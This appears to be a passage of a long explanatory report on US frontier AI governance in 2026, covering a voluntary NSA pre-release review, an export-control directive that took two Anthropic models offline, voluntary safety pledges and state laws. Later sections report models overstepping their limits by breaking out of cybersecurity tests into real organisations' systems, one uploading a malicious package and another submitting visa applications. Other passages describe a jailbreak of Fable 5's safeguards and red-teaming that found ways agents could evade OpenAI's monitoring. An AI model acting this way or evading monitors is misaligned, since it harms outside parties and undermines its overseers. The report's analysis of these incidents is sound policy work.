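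In July the administration appeared to take more control of early access. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen which organisations could use their most capable cyber models. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, two people familiar with the matter said the administration was now dictating who got access. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approvals for private companies' releases.

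This evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI did not feel free to release GPT-5.6 widely until officials agreed. OpenAI confirmed the request and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) noted. The evidence for a general rule is weaker because it depends heavily on one company's decision in June. Nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain whether the company acted from fear, agreement about the danger or a wish for good relations with a customer. It would be a clearer test if a company refused such a request and released its model anyway.

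Even if the scheme is not a licensing system, companies lack some of the protections a licensing system would offer. Just Security, a national security law site, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But a company that agrees to a private request has no formal refusal to challenge in court. By late June, some in the industry were so frustrated that they wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

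### Objections to the design of the review

Because the threshold is secret, a developer may not know whether its model is covered without asking. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria are also not subject to the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency, and that their governments may object.

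The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already work with the defence agencies on AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. An extra assessor would add time to a review that has only 30 days, but the proposal would let outside experts catch errors without making the benchmark public.

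Representative Lori Trahan would go further and move oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The national security agencies also have an interest in using the models themselves. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants early use of a model may be less independent in judging when others should have it.

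The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a model a month before its rivals can repair its systems first, and a software company could gain a commercial advantage. The Center for American Progress worries about political favouritism, such as officials giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without published criteria. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

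The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The reported phrase "national security risk" might cover biology, but the framework reportedly does not define the term.

Finally, the scheme does not cover companies that choose not to take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Companies that do take part face some risk too, as the Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

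### The case for secrecy and for voluntary participation

The NSA has good reason to keep its benchmark secret. If it published the tasks, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and the scores would mean less. CAISI keeps its PortBench test private for a similar reason. Publishing the threshold could also show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry American officials most. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, because the government could publish the types of model covered, the timetable and the criteria for partners without revealing any test tasks.

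Because participation was voluntary, Trump could set up the review at once, without waiting for Congress or finding a statute to support a compulsory scheme. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before he signed the order, accepted that even a voluntary review would delay participating companies and let officials favour some partners over others, but they thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks. They argued that without a settled process, officials would still seek access to models, but through private contacts and on terms that changed from case to case.

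The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, gives another reason to avoid compulsory vetting. If a company cannot earn revenue from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions, including control over what the model says. This is a serious objection to licensing by the executive branch, but it applies equally to an informal system that companies are afraid to refuse. It therefore supports the order only if participation is truly voluntary.

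That may become less true even without threats. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, customers and business partners will come to see the review as a normal precaution, and a company that declines it will have to explain why.

### Order 14409 and Biden's order compared

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for biology models | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
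| Duty on companies | Report plans, security measures and test results | None |
| Who tests | The developer | The government |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Timing | Continuing reports | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Main agency | Commerce Department | NSA for the benchmark, with the Treasury and CISA for the framework |
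| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No specific statute |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Biden's order compelled companies to answer questions but did not give officials access to the model. Trump's order asks companies for that access, which they can refuse. If a company agrees, officials can find dangers that the developer missed or never tested for.

Developers could also calculate in advance whether Biden's order covered them, because the government published the compute threshold, whereas under Order 14409 they have to ask. But Order 14409 lets the NSA identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss.

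Sacks feared that a later president could easily make the review compulsory. That president would still need a statute, and the power Biden used to collect information would probably not be enough.

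## The June 2026 directive that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Order 14409, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order itself gave officials no power to block a model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

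### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that find and fix flaws in important software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by June, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

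According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had already helped the company test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

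The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. The order did not restrict Americans' access, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company withdrew both models worldwide within hours. It kept its other models running.

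### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not describe a specific flaw. The immediate cause was reportedly a finding by Amazon researchers that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

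David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a fuller version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He considered the weakness serious enough to help someone make a cyber weapon work, and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

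Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that experts already knew about. After two more weeks of work, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic argued that because no developer can prevent every jailbreak, recalling a model over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

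Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion and ran the comparisons itself. The comparisons also don't address part of the government's concern, because a bypass that yields little today might show an attacker how to reach abilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic replied that it deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that this bypass only unlocked requests within that margin. The government's evidence is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

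Some observers suspected a political motive. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive. Others thought Anthropic had invited the controls by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

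### How a single letter could stop a model

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover technical knowledge as well as goods, and knowledge can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California gives controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

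BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the method familiar but this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

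The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main powers that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

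This procedure does not depend on a safety test. The military intelligence regulation concerns who might use an item and for what purpose, so Commerce did not have to set a passing score or show that Fable 5 had fallen below one. Commerce can also issue an is-informed letter without the public comments that usually precede a rule, and the letter binds the company as soon as it arrives. Kessler said that BIS did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The company gets no hearing beforehand. It can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, but must obey in the meantime.

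Commerce may still have skipped the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Four House members from both parties asked about this on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

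### The dispute over hosted models

Anthropic runs Fable 5 on servers that customers reach over the internet. When a bank analyst in London types in a question, only the answer crosses the border, and the analyst never sees the model's weights or source code. If this is not an export, Commerce had no authority to require an export licence.

Much of the existing law supports that objection. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Even giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend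 export controls to remote access, which members would have had little reason to do if the law already covered it.

Commerce can make three arguments in reply:

- The weights are clearly technology, so a control on them could at least cover foreign employees of Anthropic who handle them.
- Some answers may themselves be technology, because the regulations include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.
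- A foreign company could use distillation, training its own model on a huge number of answers, and so acquire much of the technology without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

The first argument is sound but would affect few people. The second would support a control on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify the dangerous ones. The third has the same weakness as the case of the finished program, because BIS does not treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release. Commerce's case was therefore weakest against ordinary customers, and the need to exclude foreign customers forced the worldwide shutdown. The letter is also hard to reconcile with a regulation about particular countries, because it covered a British hospital as well as a Chinese intelligence agency.

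The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the directive cancelled. The company argued that no statute authorised the order and invoked the major questions doctrine. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so Legion no longer had an immediate need for the injunction it had planned to seek.

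In November BIS issued a public rule on a related problem, Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Because the rule controls chips by how they are used, BIS did not have to claim that remote access is itself an export.

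### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived, and its co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Commerce knew who these users were, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public again on 1 July.

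By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, it is unclear what standard Fable 5 failed on 12 June and met on 30 June.

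Lutnick's letter of 30 June, described by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gave three commitments by Anthropic as reasons for lifting the controls:

1. to look for security risks and deal with them;
2. to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
3. to report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, and offered staff and computing power to help with the tests. The letter's reported terms do not include these extra promises, so Anthropic might be able to withdraw them without formally breaking the agreement. But doing so would carry a considerable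 risk, since Lutnick could decide that circumstances have changed and reimpose the controls.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to step in, but they would have reason to check it, since it would be used to judge the companies that wrote it.

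### Later threats to use the power

Kessler made the clearest later threat at the July hearing. A member asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in Order 14409.

In a 3 August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators asked what legal authority officials relied on when they requested changes to a model, including when they raised the prospect of export controls. They also asked how a company could present its own evidence or appeal. By September, relations with Anthropic had improved. The company released successors to both models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. In an interview that day, Lutnick said he trusted the company and that "they've done what we asked,"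 according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### Export control as a substitute for a testing law

In June 2026 the federal government could not make Anthropic test Fable 5 for dangerous cyber abilities, show officials the results or delay the launch. It could still remove the model from the market three days after the launch. A testing law would normally require a test first and restrict the model only if it failed.

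The one real advantage of export controls is speed. If officials had found a truly dangerous flaw in a model available to hundreds of millions of people, they could not have waited months for a new regulation. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

Export controls are poorly suited to the danger. The letter locked out foreign researchers who might have helped to fix the flaw, but it would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship. A licence requirement also does little to control an open-weight model once people around the world have copied it.

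Officials also had few milder options under this law. Rasser proposes a statutory review agency that would match its response to the danger. It could require a repair and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and restrict access for a more serious one. In an emergency, it would check the evidence within 72 hours before ordering a temporary restriction, then have 30 days to issue written findings. Several bills in Congress would also create emergency powers.

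### Effects on the voluntary review

The directive gave companies a strong reason to cooperate with the review under Order 14409. A developer that declined now had to consider that Commerce could cut off its foreign customers in an afternoon. Kessler also presented the controls as a step towards common standards for frontier models. When members of Congress asked whether the administration would publish rules for evaluating these models, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

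Critics answer that the episode made the review less credible because Anthropic had already cooperated. It had given the government access to Fable 5 before launch and reportedly had its approval, yet the directive still took the model offline. Companies may conclude that passing a review does not protect them. Rasser says the voluntary approach failed "on its own terms", since the administration imposed its harshest restriction on AI only ten days after ruling out compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that his office had worked to "analyze and approve" the model, which made voluntary review harder to distinguish from licensing.

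Both sides can be right because they mean different things by credibility. The threat of export controls makes companies more likely to take part, but also makes their consent less meaningful and the outcome harder to predict. Customers care mostly about the outcome. Legion told the court that losing the models was threatening its survival, and the five senators warned that foreign governments and companies might choose Chinese models to avoid a similar interruption. They noted that shares in one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the shutdown, though this reflects investors' expectations rather than the number of customers who switched.

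## Company pledges to governments, from 2023 to 2026

AI developers have made three sets of promises to governments about safety testing, none of them legally binding. Seven companies made the first to the Biden White House in July 2023. Sixteen made the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and six signed the third with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
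|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming of major new models | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment during training and deployment |
| Role of outsiders | Independent experts help with red-teaming | Companies consider outside evaluations as appropriate | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
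| Who learns the results | The public | The public, with more detail for governments | A committee of the company's board |
| Promise to hold back a dangerous model | No | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below a threshold | No |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first companies to sign the White House pledges were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI is not on the list. The White House named only the companies that agreed, so it is unclear whether any refused.

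The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) contains eight promises, on subjects ranging from labelling AI-generated images to protecting model weights. In the first, each company promised that its own staff and outside experts would red-team every major public release the commitments covered. The testers would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of adversarial tests, but they could leave out details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

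These promises applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant models better than GPT-4. A company that had fallen behind could therefore release a model as good as GPT-4 without any red-teaming and still keep its word. For the September signatories the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

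The commitments also did not specify what a company should do about a bad result. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that senior managers did not have to see the red team's findings before deciding on a release. Outside experts did not have to test the final version either, so the experts might examine an earlier one that later training would change.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

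The signatories of the second set were more international. They included the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The American company xAI also signed. Apple and DeepSeek were not among the first 16. The British government later added more names, and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20, including Nvidia.

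Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out how the framework should work:

1. The company defines thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and gives specific examples.
2. It assesses how close its models are to those thresholds.
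3. It explains which safeguards it will use to keep the risk below them.
4. It continues to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the fourth step connects a test result to the decision whether to release a model. But the company chooses the thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them. It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons, so it could raise a threshold that a new model was about to reach.

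The companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The most detailed evidence concerns the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red teams or offered rewards to outsiders who found faults. They searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and awarded a point only where they found public evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

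The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

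Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three available points, which limits the average to 20.8 percent.

The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report faults, with an average score of 34 percent. Wang and colleagues found evidence that only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. Only those two companies earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

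These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, apart from the reports on new models, and may have good reasons to keep their defences against theft secret. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise. On the other hand, the researchers relied on the companies' own statements and gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Half the companies made no models that generate images or sound, but they could still earn points for labelling such content.

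The study also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, since OpenAI might have red-teamed its models anyway. Wang and colleagues blamed this uncertainty partly on the design of the commitments, because the White House had created no way to monitor them. They recommended that future pledges define what counts as compliance and have companies publish their progress, perhaps after six months.

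There is less evidence about whether companies kept their Seoul commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, so at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories did neither that year. A published framework shows only that a company kept its promise to write one. Outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise to hold back a dangerous model unless they know how its models performed against the thresholds.

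At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute had already begun some testing by then, which is consistent with one company having cooperated.

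### Models that broke out of tests in the summer of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

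Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express put the number of companies at three (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

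The break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an OpenAI model, was the main cause of the new demands for safeguards. According to a New York Times report cited by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI had ignored security concerns that its staff raised months earlier. The plaintiffs in a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI argue that the break-in violated California's computer fraud law and that the model's autonomy is no defence.

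The promises of 2023 and 2024 would probably not have prevented these incidents. Those promises were mainly meant to ensure that companies found dangers before the public could use a model, but these models did damage during the tests. A company that red-teamed more thoroughly might even have had more incidents unless it also isolated its test systems better.

### The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026

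Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was mainly responsible for the third pledge, according to Politico's sources. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to Zuckerberg's conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Trump and the executives agreed to the pledge over lunch at the White House.

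Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, although both had joined the two earlier pledges. Microsoft did, however, agree in early December, along with other companies, to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

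Trump published the new pledge as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is a clear reference to the summer's incidents.
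2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

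Trump called the document "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. He overstated the difficulty, since the American and British testing institutes had been examining frontier models for more than two years.

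Suppose a developer discovers shortly before launch that its new model gives novices real help with making a nerve agent, and that users can easily get past the safeguards. Under the 2023 commitments, the developer had to look for this danger and publish what it responsibly could, but it could still launch. Under the Seoul commitments, it would have to hold the model back if its framework treated such help as intolerable. Under the Joint Commitment, the internal controls should detect the danger and the board committee should see that staff deal with it, but the developer can launch before they have.

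### The SI Force and the deadlines of 3 December

On the day of the lunch, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. By 4 October he had announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

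Another incident prompted the force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the force had adopted its charter and told companies to report incidents. It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the Joint Commitment provides no penalties for it to impose.

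The Joint Commitment originally had no timetable. On 3 December the force met the six signatories and agreed on dates with them. SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

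- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its pledge. If a company has not named an auditor by January, for example, journalists and members of Congress can ask why. But the deadlines are for setting up a system of checks, so a company could meet all of them before anyone has examined a model.

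### What the auditors will do

The auditors' job is still unclear. Under the Joint Commitment, they would assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". According to the White House statement of 3 December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could be a much larger task. An auditor who only checks controls might confirm that a monitoring program runs on every training job and report no problems, while one responsible for model safety would also have to determine whether the program could catch a model that was trying to avoid it. That would require access to the model.

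The published terms also do not define independence. Each company chooses its own auditor, and can choose an auditor that depends on the company for other work. Audits of AI safety frameworks had no standard form at the start of 2026, unlike financial audits, in which auditors apply common accounting standards.

There is also no date by which the auditors must finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company that signs a contract on 31 December meets the deadline even if the first report arrives two years later, after several more models have come out. The report goes to the board committee, and the company does not have to show it to the government or the public.

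The committee may also have limited power. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so independent directors would find it hard to stop a release he wanted.

### The outside assessors already at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the six signatories had given outsiders access before the December meeting, on more specific terms than those of the Joint Commitment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

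OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An earlier project at OpenAI suggests what such access can achieve. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. The researchers also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable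 as GPT-6 Astra.

An auditor who only checked that the existing system ran as designed could have missed both problems. However, the access was voluntary, and METR lacks the legal right of entry that bank examiners have. The power to redact also matters, because METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from material the public could not see.

The Joint Commitment allows either an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to use these arrangements to meet the December deadline. Doing so could set a useful precedent for the other four companies, but nothing obliges them to offer the same access.

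### A first draft of the law or a substitute for it

Supporters can argue that pledges prepare the way for legislation. The 2023 commitments were meant to last only until regulations covered the same subjects, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Three months later, Biden's executive order made it compulsory to report red-team results. California later made safety frameworks, which companies had promised in Seoul, compulsory for large developers. By then several companies had written one, so legislators had examples to work from and could see that the requirement was workable.

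In 2023 Ee and O'Brien wrote that it was unclear whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or block it. A government can point to a pledge as proof that it has acted, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. In Britain, voluntary testing has continued while ministers delay the law they promised.

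Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a temporary substitute for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. After the lunch, Speaker Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

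It is hard to show that pledges have caused the delay in Washington. Trump opposed a testing law before anyone drafted the Joint Commitment, and Congress had been deadlocked for years. California legislated despite the pledges. Pledges seem to help legislators who already want to act and give others an excuse not to.

If Congress does act, its choice of which pledge to copy will matter. The 2026 text gives auditors a stronger role than the earlier ones, but its main author was a company that would have to follow the resulting law, and it omits the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A law based on the four layers alone would require companies to check their controls but still let them release a model that had failed every test.

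## The California and New York laws and the federal effort to override them

In Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to do this, with fines for those that don't. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law specifies a test that a model must undergo. The Trump administration wants a single, lighter federal standard to override state AI laws, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed one.

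### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

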